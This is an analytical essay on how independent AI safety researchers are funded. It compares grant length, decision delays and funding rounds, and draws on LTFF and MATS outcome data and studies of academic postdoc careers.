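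### Longer grants for people with a record

Ryan Carey made the fullest argument for longer awards, proposing that people be funded for two to five years at a time. Twelve months seemed to him the norm even for highly capable people, and some who had gone years without a refusal still had to apply every year. He thought longer grants would save applicants and reviewers time and make planning easier, but that the greatest benefit would be career security, which people value more as they get older, especially if they are trying to raise children. He suspected that funders overlooked this because most of them had more or less permanent jobs.

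Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, disagreed. He thought places with the most job security, such as government departments and tenured faculties, got the least out of each person. A funder that commits $300,000 to one senior person for three years gives up the chance to back somebody better in years two and three. Many funders could not make that commitment, because they raise money for roughly the next year and their donors complain if it sits in the bank.

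S.E. Montgomery, who had lived on grants and stopped largely because of the insecurity, asked Chen for evidence and said that research on job insecurity mostly suggested the opposite. She also noted that parents, people with big mortgages and people who support relatives may never apply for a six-month grant, so a funder that only compares its short-term grantees with one another will not notice that they are missing.

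Part of this disagreement is about whether funding should continue by default. Another commenter, Larks, compared a one-year contract whose holder may reapply with an ordinary American job, which the employer can end with two weeks' notice. The contract gives about 50 more weeks of security on paper, but many people prefer the job because it continues unless someone decides to end it. Chen liked the idea of grants that renew every month by default, with regular updates from the grantee. Montgomery suggested longer grants that either side could end by giving notice.

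In the example of the ten newcomers, a notice clause compares well with ordinary six-month grants. If everyone gets a two-year award and the fund gives the eight weaker people three months' notice after six months, the six-month tests cost $500,000, the notice pay $200,000 and the rest of the two strong researchers' awards $300,000. The total is $1 million, or $500,000 per strong researcher. Six-month grants cost less per strong researcher only if more than about 71% of the strong people stay. A fund that expects to lose a third of its best grantees because they worry about renewal should therefore prefer the notice clause, provided that the clause reassures them.

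Aaron Scher saw another advantage in one-year awards. A three-year grant encourages people to continue with their proposed project even after they have found something better to do, whereas if everyone has to reapply each year, a new project takes no more paperwork than the old one. He thought this mattered most for junior people, who change direction more often. Carey accepted single-year funding for early-career researchers, who need less job security on average, but found it hard to justify for people and organisations with significant track records. The arithmetic also supports this distinction, because a one-year grant has little value as a test when the funder already knows how well the recipient performs.

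Some people also hope that longer grants would encourage researchers to take more risks. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which the offer of a longer hypothetical grant made academics more willing to take risks only if they already had tenure. Few independent researchers have anything like tenure, so a longer grant may make them less anxious without changing what they choose to study.

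### Three researchers on serial funding

Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes why he left the field after four years. He started in 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University, with a bachelor's degree in computer science, and spent much of that year trying to get a job or internship at an AI alignment organisation. He then supported himself with part-time work and wrote software in his own time, partly to persuade employers to hire him. In 2018 he applied to the research organisation Ought, which did not hire him, but he improved one of its programs anyway. Paul Christiano then gave him nine months of funding, spread over the year from January 2019. Möhn asked for about $5,000 a month, from which he paid his own social insurance and tried to save enough to keep working through periods without funding.

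When that money ended, he applied to two funds, including the LTFF, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams do research, had accepted him for 2020 and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to live on from March to May. He decided to look for work in software.

Möhn says that everyone treated him well, and he blames himself for most of what went wrong. He thinks he went after results and jobs too early, when he should have spent his first two years learning the basics of machine learning. He jumped from one subject to another, so he kept starting from scratch. He also dawdled, and fixed the habit too late. He lived far from the main research centres and could not move for family reasons, so he needed an employer who would take a remote worker.

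He clearly wanted a lasting post, but he does not blame his failure on a shortage of them. He writes that Christiano saw nine months of his work, which was not obviously good enough to justify paying for more, and stopped funding it. This is how a funder would hope a short grant works. The researcher did not leave the field altogether. His author profile on the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* points to Ashgro for examples of "projects we're sponsoring", which suggests that he later worked there. Ashgro, which Hepburn founded, gives projects a legal and financial home so that they don't have to set up their own charity.

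John Wentworth gave a much more positive account in 2021. He was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, and called the work "an awesome job". But he warns that the one-day application depends on a lot of unpaid preparation. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he advises newcomers to read widely, work out a strategy, publish it and respond to criticism before they apply. He also mentions that he knew some of the people making grant decisions, and that the fund had more money than good projects at the time.

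Steven Byrnes told Wagner in August 2022 that he had not left his old job until his first one-year grant was final, and that every renewal since had come well before the money ran out, though he acknowledged that this was only one case. He reasoned that someone who wins a grant one year should be able to win another the next, with more experience and better connections, unless funding for the whole field got worse, which he thought unlikely to happen soon. FTX collapsed three months later. Zhang broadly agreed with the reasoning but thought it overstated for first grants, which funders may be using just as a test. He strongly encouraged people on three-month or one-year grants not to count on the security of an ordinary job unless their funder had explicitly promised it.

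These accounts can't show how common each experience is. Möhn wrote a farewell, and Wentworth wrote a guide to get people into a career that was going well for him. Grantees who found the life tolerable and then took a university job had little reason to post about it. A reliable estimate would require following up with everyone who received a grant in some period, including those who left.

### Waiting for an answer

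Hepburn complains mostly about waiting for funding decisions. AI Safety Support was an Australian charity that coached newcomers, sent out a newsletter and ran an online chat group. It had previously won grants from the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another charitable funder. In *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, Hepburn announced an indefinite pause. The money had run out while the organisation waited for an LTFF decision. Hepburn was also burnt out and did not want to be in charge the next time it needed funding, even if the full grant came through.

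A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that the LTFF was short of money and had therefore not decided on the application. Hepburn concluded that the fund would already have rejected an application below its usual bar. A few weeks earlier, a donor who could have paid for a whole year had held back, mainly because the LTFF had not decided. The donor assumed that the fund had plenty of money and knew of some problem. Hepburn believes that knowing the fund's real position would have helped win the donor over.

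According to comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, the fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its bar. One applicant from April 2023 emailed twice but waited four months without an answer, and the fund apologised for missing both messages.

Bergal, who chaired the fund in those years, accepted a fair share of the blame in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. The fund had gone from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023, and she thought that the fund, run by people who mostly worked on it part-time, was badly set up for that load. She gives a mean response time of 54 days, compared with the median of 29. The mean covers the fund's whole history and she calls it very unstable, but the gap implies that a minority of applicants waited a very long time.

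An experienced nonprofit fundraiser defended the fund, guessing that about 80% of institutional funders take longer than two months to answer. But a two-month wait is harder for a researcher whose whole living depends on one application than for a charity, since most charities that apply to foundations have other income in the meantime.

Hepburn would rather have a slow answer on a known date than a fast one at an unknown time. In Hepburn's view, an applicant who expects a decision in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than one who expects it in 90 and gets it in 85. Publishing a median response time can make things worse, because applicants can't tell whether five days past the median is late enough to justify a reminder. Hepburn lost a lot of sleep over whether to send another email, for fear of seeming pushy to the person who would decide the application.

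Renewals troubled Hepburn most. An acquaintance of Hepburn's got a year of funding, applied for another, and was turned down. Hepburn compares this to an employee who works hard for nearly a year without ever meeting their manager, then loses the job without severance pay when a different manager reads a written report. To the grantee, it feels like being "fired by someone I have never met".

The LTFF's managers saw a renewal as a new bet, so Gleave could say that the bar was higher the second time. A grantee who has spent a year on the work sees it as keeping a job. Carey similarly observed that people get angry when an employer asks them to reapply for their own position. A commenter on Carey's proposal suggested tapering off a grantee's funding, so that $1 million for one year would automatically bring $200,000 for the next. The funder could still use its judgement about when to stop,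 and an individual on $100,000 would get another $20,000, enough for about ten weeks of job-hunting at the same pay.

Hepburn's evidence is clearly biased toward bad experiences, as Hepburn partly acknowledges. People with bad experiences got in touch after the announcement, and their conversations convinced Hepburn that the LTFF might do more harm than good, but satisfied grantees had no reason to get in touch. However, several of the people who did had won grants and then left their work, or the field, to avoid applying again, and all of them would appear as successes in a record of successful applications.

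### Rolling applications or fixed rounds

Hepburn proposed replacing rolling applications with rounds. The fund would open to applicants and donors on the same day, close to both 90 days later, and promise decisions by a date it could easily meet. With a fixed budget and a fixed set of applications, it would only need to rank the applications against each other. It would have no reason to reject someone in case a better applicant turned up next week, or to delay an approval in the hope of more donations. At the end it would publish how much applicants had asked for and how much it had paid, so that rejected applicants would know whether they were rejected for lack of money. Another applicant added that deadlines help people who procrastinate, and make rejection easier to accept when applicants can see who won.

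Habryka defended rolling applications, saying that a significant share of the LTFF's most valuable grants needed an answer very quickly and that applications varied enormously in how long they took to judge. With fixed rounds, he argued, an easy application waits months for no reason, while a good one that is hard to assess may be rejected because the deadline has arrived. Hepburn agreed that rounds have both problems but said that separate funds should serve the different needs. He argued that because the LTFF used one form for every kind of applicant, it could not tell any of them what to expect, and that its size kept other funders from trying to meet those needs.

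In 2023 Habryka organised Lightspeed Grants, which gave out about $10 million and set a date for its decisions. Hepburn thought it kept applicants much better informed than the LTFF did. As the deadline passed, Habryka explained in the discussion of Carey's proposal that he had allowed about a week for the donors to decide how much to give and through which evaluators, but that it would probably take three. The volume of applications had also led to mistakes that added about four days. One fast-track applicant was approved within a week but still had not been paid two months later. Habryka later described the overruns as mild. He estimated that running such rounds regularly would cost around $500,000 a year in staff time and evaluators' fees, which nobody was funding.

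When a funder runs 90-day rounds, a researcher living on consecutive grants who just misses a deadline waits up to three months for the next one to close, and then for the decision. Rolling applications let them apply at any time, but they have to guess when the answer will come. Fixed dates suit a researcher with eight months of savings better than one with eight weeks, who needs a quick answer.

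Since the LTFF closed, applicants have had access to both rolling funding and funding rounds. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the Transformative AI Fund decides on applications as they come in, and EA Funds says it aims to respond quickly and reliably. Habryka's new venture, Lightcone Commons, accepts applications at any time, including from individuals, but pays out in rounds planned for roughly every three months. The first round was expected to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. With the applicants' agreement, the LTFF's managers moved almost all of the fund's applications into it.

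## Where recipients ended up

By EA Funds' count, the LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the only systematic public check on what became of the recipients, and it covers 23 of those grants. They were awarded in the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something.

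Nuño Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google and on two forums where people in the field post their work, and contacted very few people directly. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. He judged each of the others by whether the recipient had achieved the purpose the fund gave for the grant, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

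| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), with 41% of the money, met or beat expectations. Sempere describes the success rate as 30 to 40%. Part of him found that disappointing, but he thought it might suit a fund that deliberately backs risky projects. One commenter instead wondered whether results this good meant that the fund was too cautious.

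Sempere found very little about six of the grants, which accounted for 36% of the money. The success rate is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. He first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the quiet grantees, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

According to Sempere, grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seem to have done significantly better, though he gives no figures. A colleague who read his private notes on each grant had the same impression, and distinguished people who had previously produced something valuable from people who merely looked prestigious. Sempere takes this to suggest that people could first work for free, show that they can do the work and get paid later.

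That weakens the case for using short grants as tests, but a fund that relied only on past work would mostly miss people who can't afford to work unpaid first.

Sempere's categories describe projects rather than careers, so a researcher who wrote a good paper and then spent two years failing to get hired would count as a success in his table. One of the two assessments he published concerns Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made afterwards averaged 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. The rating doesn't show whether Miles wanted a job or had one. Sempere also told a commenter that individuals pursuing research had mostly done well, at least where he could see the results, and that only one of the grants had paid for study.

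### The evaluation the fund promised

In 2023 a manager of the LTFF said the fund had no public figures on what fraction of people with upskilling grants, which pay for a period of study, were doing useful work in the field several years later. The fund was working on retrospective evaluations, which would look at upskilling grants in particular, and hoped to share figures in a few months. It wanted outside groups to do most of the work, to reduce bias. Its own light internal checks suggested that the grants often got people into useful work faster.

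The fund does not appear to have published that evaluation. In June 2024, *Review of Past Grants* still criticized EA Funds for publishing payout reports but no outcome reports, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* contains no results either. The successor fund has promised regular reports with an impact assessment, the first due before the end of 2026.

Reviewing grantees when they reapplied could not fill the gap, because people who find a job after six months or give up do not apply for a renewal. The managers therefore heard least from the people whose outcomes would be most useful for judging whether grants lead to jobs.

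### Who counts as working in the field

MATS has followed its alumni more closely than the LTFF followed its grantees. In January 2026, after 446 fellows, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. In the autumn it reported that 75% of alumni from before 2026 were working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". It published no counting method with either figure.

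Part of the difference may come from who was counted. In a call for applicants in autumn 2025, MATS gave the same 80%, but only for alumni who had graduated before 2025. In January, it gave the 80% without that restriction. If MATS reused the old number without recalculating it, the 75% may be its first figure to include the 2025 fellows, many of whom had only recently finished or were still on extensions. Some older alumni may also have left the field, or MATS may have tightened its definition. If both percentages cover the same 446 people, the gap is about 22 people.

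In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that 80% of the 446 had gone on to "permanent jobs in AI safety". He added that not all of these were salaried posts, because some people were independent researchers with grants from the LTFF or Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which he thought was a fine situation to be in. He put the share with employment of any kind at about 98%.

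The 80% comes to about 357 people, and the figure would be the same whether all of them had open-ended jobs or half of them lived on six-month grants. Counting both makes sense for MATS, which aims to get people working on AI safety. But under Kidd's definition, a fellow who has held grants for three years while applying for jobs every month counts as placed, and a study of people stuck on short-term grants would need to identify such fellows separately.

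### Jobs and grants in the surveys

MATS's surveys separate the two groups a little better. The most recent, sent in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses, a little over a quarter of the alumni at the time. MATS later broke down 106 respondents' answers by cohort, including whether they had received any funding since the programme.

| Cohorts | Respondents | Received funding after MATS |
|---|---|---|
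| Fourth to sixth (summer 2023 to summer 2024) | 43 | 33 (77%) |
| Seventh and eighth (winter 2024–25 and summer 2025) | 63 | 16 (25%) |

The counts in the table come from adding up MATS's percentages for each cohort, so they could be off by one or two. Most respondents from the older cohorts received at least one further award after the fellowship. This is unsurprising because they had had more time, and fellows in those years needed outside money for the extension itself. MATS treated a blank answer as a "no". The question was whether people had ever received funding, so a respondent who had one four-month stipend in 2024 and then joined a company is counted the same as one on a fourth grant.

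The breakdown by employer is unusable, apparently because of a coding error. It implies that about 80% of respondents worked at frontier labs, including all 18 from the extension of the summer 2025 cohort, who are unlikely to have finished it. The same analysis gives the share of each cohort at AI safety organisations as 83 to 100% in one place and 50 to 80% in another.

Respondents also named the ways MATS had helped them, most often better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). These answers fit both explanations of a long chain, since gaining skills suggests that training was unfinished, and benefiting from a stronger CV suggests competition for scarce posts.

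An earlier MATS survey, from 2024, gives the clearest split between jobs and grants. It received responses from 72 alumni of the first four programmes, a 46% response rate. Of these, 49% described their work as "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers were therefore more than a third of the respondents whom MATS would count as working in the field.

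The 49% is an upper limit on lasting jobs among respondents because it includes interns. MATS's examples of what alumni were doing also include a first-year graduate student and someone on a project at AI Safety Camp. If the 72 respondents were 46% of all alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not answer. Depending on what those 85 were doing, the share of all alumni working or interning in the field could be anywhere from 22% to 76%, and the share doing independent research anywhere from 13% to 68%. The true values are unlikely to be near those extremes, but the response rate leaves them quite uncertain.

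Just over half of the 72 (54%) had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. MATS does not say how many applied and were rejected in the first round, where most rejections happen in a crowded job market. One alumnus had applied "for years" to any AI safety post that fitted their constraints, and had tried short-term grants and found them too stressful. This person clearly meets the second condition for a holding pattern, wanting a lasting post. It is less clear whether a shortage of posts kept them out, because they do not say what their constraints were, and these may have involved a country or a visa.

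### How long the move takes

Nobody has published how long recipients take to get from a first award to a first lasting job. The closest substitute is MATS's follow-up of 18 fellows from the spring 2024 extension, about eleven months after their fellowship started. A third were doing independent research, four had started or returned to a PhD, and three had no paid work. MATS counted only one at a technical safety organisation, but elsewhere in the same retrospective it reports that about 17%, or three people, had found work at established organisations. The larger figure may include a fellow who joined a frontier lab in a role outside safety.

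After nearly a year, between one and three of these 18 people had the kind of job that most of their cohort had said they wanted. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and then did so, despite several attempts. It also reports that several people were continuing independent research while seeking permanent positions, though it doesn't give the exact number. None of the other follow-ups describes this situation so directly. Before the extension ended, a few fellows had wondered whether doing MATS a second time was their best realistic option.

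MATS put the unemployment down partly to there being fewer posts than researchers. It also mentioned thin backup plans and, in some cases, insufficient technical skill or research experience. It is hard to know how these 18 people fared later. Kidd's 98% would mean that only about nine alumni had no work of any kind at the start of 2026. If he was counting in the same way, most of those unemployed in 2024 had probably found work by then.

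*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* by Christopher Clay is based on 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships, including MATS. Clay chose fellowships that he thought could lead straight to a job, and found that 72 people (11.1%) had gone on to another fellowship. The rate was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, another research fellowship. Clay was surprised that so many took a second fellowship at about the same level, but a commenter wasn't, reasoning that changing careers takes some people six months instead of three.

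Clay's totals also imply that at least 13 people, about 2% of the sample, did three or more fellowships. Eighty people had done a fellowship before the one under study and 72 had done one after, but only 139 had done any other fellowship, so at least 13 must have done both. This probably understates how many people held a series of awards, because the profiles include current participants who have had no time to take another, people are less likely to list less prestigious programmes, and LTFF grants don't count as fellowships.

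Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, which seems to agree with MATS's figure. But Clay made the estimate quickly, with AI tools and personal judgement, and without formally defining the category. Because both figures are loosely defined, their agreement only weakly confirms either one.

### Strong applicants and no comparison group

Even an accurate 80% would not show how much the awards helped. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS fellowship, about 600 reached the stage where mentors rank applicants, and about 120 got offers. People who pass that selection have good prospects whatever they do next. Kidd says applicants with research experience do much better in the programme than those without it, and Sempere noticed something similar among grantees.

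A comparison group would help separate the effect of the award from the strength of the applicants. MATS could use its waiting list, which holds applicants whom mentors ranked just below the cutoff. If, for example, 75% of the fellows admitted near the cutoff were working in the field two years later, compared with 60% of the waitlisted applicants, the fellowship's effect would be roughly 15 percentage points. The LTFF had a similar group in 2023, when a shortage of money led it to hold back applications it would normally have funded. Nobody seems to have followed up either group.

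MATS describes its 2025 survey as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and suggests treating it as an upper bound on the programme's impact. It is less clear whether the survey makes waits for a job look shorter or longer than they are. People who left the field in frustration probably didn't reply, which hides the worst outcomes. Alumni settled at a company may not have replied either, while those still looking for work have a reason to stay in touch with an organisation that circulates job openings. MATS alumni also passed a harder selection than the typical LTFF grantee, so the average grantee probably waits longer than the average alumnus.

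### Two numbers that would settle more

The number of months between a person's first award and first lasting job would be much more informative than the share of alumni still in the field, but it has to cover everyone who started, including those who never got a job. Suppose ten people received a first award in January 2023. By January 2026, five have found lasting jobs, after 6, 9, 12, 18 and 30 months. Three are still on grants, and two have left for ordinary software work. The median wait among the five with jobs is 12 months, but it took 30 months for half of the original ten to find a lasting job. A survey of only the employed alumni would find just the 12-month figure.

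The second number is the share of recipients still living on grants after three years, which is three in ten in this example. That would be worrying if all three were like Ben, and much less so if two of them were like Ana. So whoever runs the follow-up also needs to ask recipients every year whether they want a lasting post and how many they have applied for.

Much of the data on timing already exists. The LTFF's public records give the dates of most first grants, MATS has each fellow's start date, and LinkedIn profiles usually show when a job began. Clay lists the share of alumni still in the field after one, two and three years as an open question that the dataset could answer fairly easily, and offers access to the dataset on request. With dates for several cohorts, a researcher could check whether people leave grants sooner when employers are hiring more.

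Kidd says there are always jobs for the best people, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, and that hiring managers have money but struggle to find people who meet their standard. Managers in the fastest-growing teams already supervise so many people, 18 in one case, that they want recruits who can soon lead others. If he is right, a hiring boom should lead the most experienced people to leave grants quickly for jobs but do little for the rest, who would need training or a different kind of employer. If people at all levels of experience leave grants during a boom, most of them were already employable and had been waiting for a post.

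## What studies of academic postdocs show, and how far the likeness goes

Nobody has followed AI safety grantees from a first award to a first lasting job, but the US government has surveyed people with doctorates for decades. It surveys the same people about every two years, so economists can measure how long each person spent in postdocs and see where they worked ten years after the degree.

### Time in temporary posts

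American universities had 69,877 postdocs in 2024, the highest number on record, according to *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The British figures cover staff who do research without teaching, who make up about a fifth of UK academic staff and include many postdocs. Sahin (2026), in *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*, calculates from official data that 64% of these researchers were on fixed-term contracts in 2024–25, compared with 6% of staff who both teach and do research.

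Neither set of figures gives the length of each contract. *From Promise to Precarity*, an opinion piece about international postdocs, describes contracts of one or two years as common, but that is an impression rather than a statistic.

The total time people spend in postdocs is better documented. Kahn and Ginther (2017), in *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine*, studied 10,402 people who earned biomedical doctorates at American universities between 1980 and 2010. On average, 82.5% of each year's graduates started in a postdoc, and this group averaged 4.5 years in postdocs during the first eight years after the doctorate. People who went on to academic research jobs averaged 5.1 years in postdocs, and those who went into industry averaged 4.2. If each contract lasts one or two years, 4.5 years means three to five contracts in a row.

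Studies disagree about whether postdocs have been getting longer, as critics often say. Kahn and Ginther found no long-term trend in the average length, while Ginther and Rosenbloom write that postdocs have become longer. Part of the disagreement may come from the survey Kahn and Ginther used, which covers only people with American doctorates. In 2017 it counted 18,400 postdocs in academic institutions, while universities reported 64,733 in NCSES's separate count. Kahn and Ginther's averages therefore leave out most postdocs in the United States and don't show how long those with foreign doctorates stay.

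### Pay

A new PhD who takes a postdoc usually earns much less than a classmate who takes another job. NCSES's *Median basic annual salary for research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation plans* puts the 2024 medians across science and engineering at $63,000 for postdocs and $104,000 for other employment. The gap is widest in computing, which is also the doctorate closest to most technical AI safety work. NCSES's *Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector* gives the following medians for people who had already committed to a position in the United States in 2024:

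| Field of doctorate | Postdoc | Other academic job | Job outside academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information sciences | $70,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| Mathematics and statistics | $70,000 | $68,000 | $150,000 |
| Social sciences | $65,000 | $75,000 | $129,000 |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | $60,000 | $71,000 | $120,000 |

The last column mixes companies with government, nonprofits and self-employment, so the figure for companies alone may well be higher.

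Experience adds little to a postdoc's pay. Under NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends, Tuition/Fees* (2026), a postdoc on one of the agency's fellowships or training grants starts at $63,480 a year, and one with seven or more years' experience gets $77,076, only 21% more. NIH pays for at most three years of this support. It also gives universities $12,400 a year per postdoc for expenses including health insurance. According to Sahin, nearly 80% of full-time research-only staff in Britain earned less than £52,183 in 2024–25.

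### Insecurity and wellbeing

*Nature*'s most recent survey of postdocs appears to be from 2023. It had 3,838 respondents from 93 countries, 61% of whom worked outside their home country, according to the journal's article on the results, republished on the website Dementia Researcher. Postdocs aged 31 to 40 were more negative than those under 30 about job prospects, job security and work–life balance, and were more likely to report mental-health problems.

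This pattern is what one would expect if waiting wears people down, but it has other explanations. The journal surveyed people of different ages once instead of following the same people over time. People in their thirties are more likely to have children or a mortgage, and the survey missed anyone who had quickly left a postdoc for a good permanent job. Respondents also volunteered, and unhappy postdocs may have been more likely to do so.

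*Nature* later surveyed scientists at every career stage, in May and June 2026. Research POP's *What makes scientists happy at work?* (2026) summarises the answers of 3,882 volunteers. About 61% were at least moderately satisfied with their jobs. Salary ranked seventh among eight influences on satisfaction, below job security, and scientists in industry earned 66% more than academics but were not significantly more satisfied. Respondents in Germany were particularly happy with their pay, yet only 47% would recommend a scientific career, which the journal linked to scarce positions and short contracts. These answers support Ryan Carey's view that grantees would value longer awards mainly for the security.

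*Science Cannot Afford to Lose a Generation* cites a June 2026 meta-analysis in which 29.9% of early-career researchers reported elevated psychological distress. The meta-analysis pooled 228 samples covering 138,446 people, a wider group than postdocs. There seems to be no comparable survey of independent AI safety researchers, so we can't tell whether a grantee with four months of funding left is more or less anxious than a postdoc with fourteen months left.

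Funding cuts have also changed what young scientists expect. In March 2025, shortly after the US government began cutting and freezing research grants, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, asked biomedical PhD students and postdocs about their plans. Barely half of the 916 respondents said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than recalled feeling that way six months earlier. The response rate was 8.3%, but the economists had assembled the sample for a study of laboratory management, so they had not chosen people for their grievances. In Britain, after a series of funding cuts, only 11% of early-career physicists were preparing for a research career in the country, according to Times Higher Education's *UK physics postdocs ‘planning for alternative employment’* (2026).

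### Who reaches a permanent academic post

Ten years after the doctorate, 27.4% of the employed former postdocs in Kahn and Ginther's sample were doing research in tenured or tenure-track posts, which are permanent or can become so after several years. Another 35.1% worked in industry, and 14.7% did academic research off the tenure track, often in jobs that depended on grants. The odds had worsened by 2013, when only 21.0% of former postdocs had a tenured or tenure-track research post at the ten-year mark.

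Other estimates range widely. According to Ginther and Rosenbloom, Andalib and colleagues found that 17% of scientists who become postdocs get tenure-track jobs. Yueran Duan and colleagues, in *Where postdoctoral journeys lead*, found that 41% of postdocs left academia, so 59% became faculty members.

Most of the gap probably comes from definitions. Kahn and Ginther's 27.4% covers only tenured and tenure-track researchers. Adding academic researchers off the tenure track brings the total to 42%. Another 23% of former postdocs either had academic jobs without research or worked for governments and nonprofits, so between 42% and 65% of the sample still worked in academia, a range that includes Duan's 59%. Duan's study also included only people with a publication record and a public CV on a networking site, which probably favours successful academics, and left out anyone whose career had not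 gone from doctorate to postdoc to a faculty or non-academic job. For someone starting a biomedical postdoc and hoping for a professorship, one in five is a better guide than three in five.

### Effects of the postdoc and of the person

Kahn and Ginther compared people who started in a postdoc with those who went straight to work. In the first four years after the doctorate, the postdocs earned a median of $44,724 a year and the others $73,662, in 2013 dollars. The former postdocs still earned $12,002 less in the tenth year, after the economists adjusted for field, year, demographic differences and several signs of ability, and the gap stayed statistically significant for 13 years. Over 15 years, former postdocs who ended up in industry earned 21% less in present value, a loss of about $240,000. Those in government and nonprofits earned 17% less.

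Kahn and Ginther found that people from better-ranked departments, and those who had finished their doctorates faster, were more likely to take a postdoc. Lower ability among postdocs therefore doesn't explain the earnings gap, and the true cost of a postdoc may be higher than their estimate. However, they had no measure of how much each person cared about money. Someone who loves research may take a postdoc and later choose a lower-paid research job, and would have earned less than a classmate even without the postdoc. The study therefore does not fully separate the effect of the postdoc from the kind of person who takes one.

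Duan and colleagues studied which postdocs stay in academia. They linked a database of scientific papers to people's online CVs, which gave them 45,572 careers from all disciplines over 25 years. They counted a paper as a "hit" if it reached the top 5% of its field by citations in some year before the person's first faculty job. People with a hit from their postdoc were much more likely to become faculty, while a hit from the doctorate mattered less. People who published faster as postdocs than they had as students also did better, regardless of how much they published overall.

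Everyone in that sample took a postdoc, so the Duan data cannot show what would have happened to them without one. Nor can they show whether a hit paper came from talent, a good supervisor, a well-equipped laboratory or a project that happened to work. The study does describe competition well. Duan's team call the departures a bottleneck unrelated to people's qualifications. That makes sense as a claim about how many leave, since the number of faculty posts determines that, but their own results show that publications help predict who leaves.

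The clearest causal evidence comes from fellowships that NIH awards to individual postdocs. Ginther and Rosenbloom describe a study by Jacob and Lefgren (2011) that compared fellowship winners with applicants who had competitive scores but narrowly missed. The two groups should be nearly identical in ability, so the fellowship probably caused any later difference between them. The winners published more and later received more NIH money. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) examined the same programme. According to Ginther and Rosenbloom, it estimated that a fellowship raised the chance of later winning NIH research funding by about 7 percentage points.

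But most applicants who narrowly missed out could still take an ordinary postdoc on a professor's grant, so the comparison shows only what a prestigious fellowship adds to the next best option. The value of a postdoc over no postdoc remains unknown. Comparing MATS fellows with people on its waiting list would have the same limit if those people often find other fellowships. It would not show the value of having any AI safety fellowship.

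Kahn and Ginther's result also raises the possibility that employers outside the field may give people little credit for time spent on grants. Diethorn and Marschke, whose work Ginther and Rosenbloom review, find that the pay penalty arises when a later job does not use the postdoctoral training. By that reasoning, two years of running experiments on language models should reduce a future software engineer's pay less than two years of mathematical theory would, though nobody has measured either effect.

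### Postdocs and grant chains compared

| Feature | Academic postdoc | Chain of AI safety grants | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one award | Often one or two years | Usually 6 to 12 months | Postdoc |
| Selections over 4.5 years | About three to five contracts, often with the same supervisor | Six to ten | Postdoc |
| Employer and benefits | Usually a university, with health insurance | No employer, and the grantee buys insurance | Postdoc |
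| Supervision | A senior scientist, who often controls the pay | A mentor during the fellowship, then usually nobody | Postdoc for guidance, grantee for freedom |
| Credential needed to start | A doctorate | None | Grantee |
| Credential gained | Near-essential for a research professorship | A portfolio that no employer formally requires | Postdoc, within academia |
| Funders | Government agencies, charities and universities, through many professors | A handful of charitable funds | Postdoc |
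| Visa | The university can sponsor one | Nobody to sponsor one | Postdoc |
| Pay against the alternative | 39% of non-academic pay for a new computing PhD | Around 70% of industry pay, by the LTFF's rule of thumb | Grantee, before insurance and gaps |
| Lasting post hoped for | Usually a professorship | An open-ended job at a company, nonprofit, university or government institute | Grantee, who has more kinds of employer to try |

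The count of selections assumes that a grantee does a three-month fellowship and a six-month extension, which leaves 45 months to fill. That would take four one-year grants, for six selections in all, or eight six-month grants, for ten. The postdoc's advantage is bigger than the difference in those counts, because someone else usually applies for the money. Ginther and Rosenbloom report that professors' research grants paid for 62% of postdocs in 2023, while 14% were on fellowships or training grants. A postdoc paid from a professor's grant depends on that professor's success with funders but does not have to reapply for their own salary every few months.

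Supervisors also have a reason to keep postdocs on, because the labour is cheap and a productive postdoc is most valuable to the laboratory just when they are ready to leave. A charitable fund gets no labour from its grantees, and the LTFF tended to set a higher bar for renewals than for first grants. Grant chains are therefore less likely than postdocs to be prolonged for the funder's convenience and more likely to stop abruptly.

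### Pay and ways out

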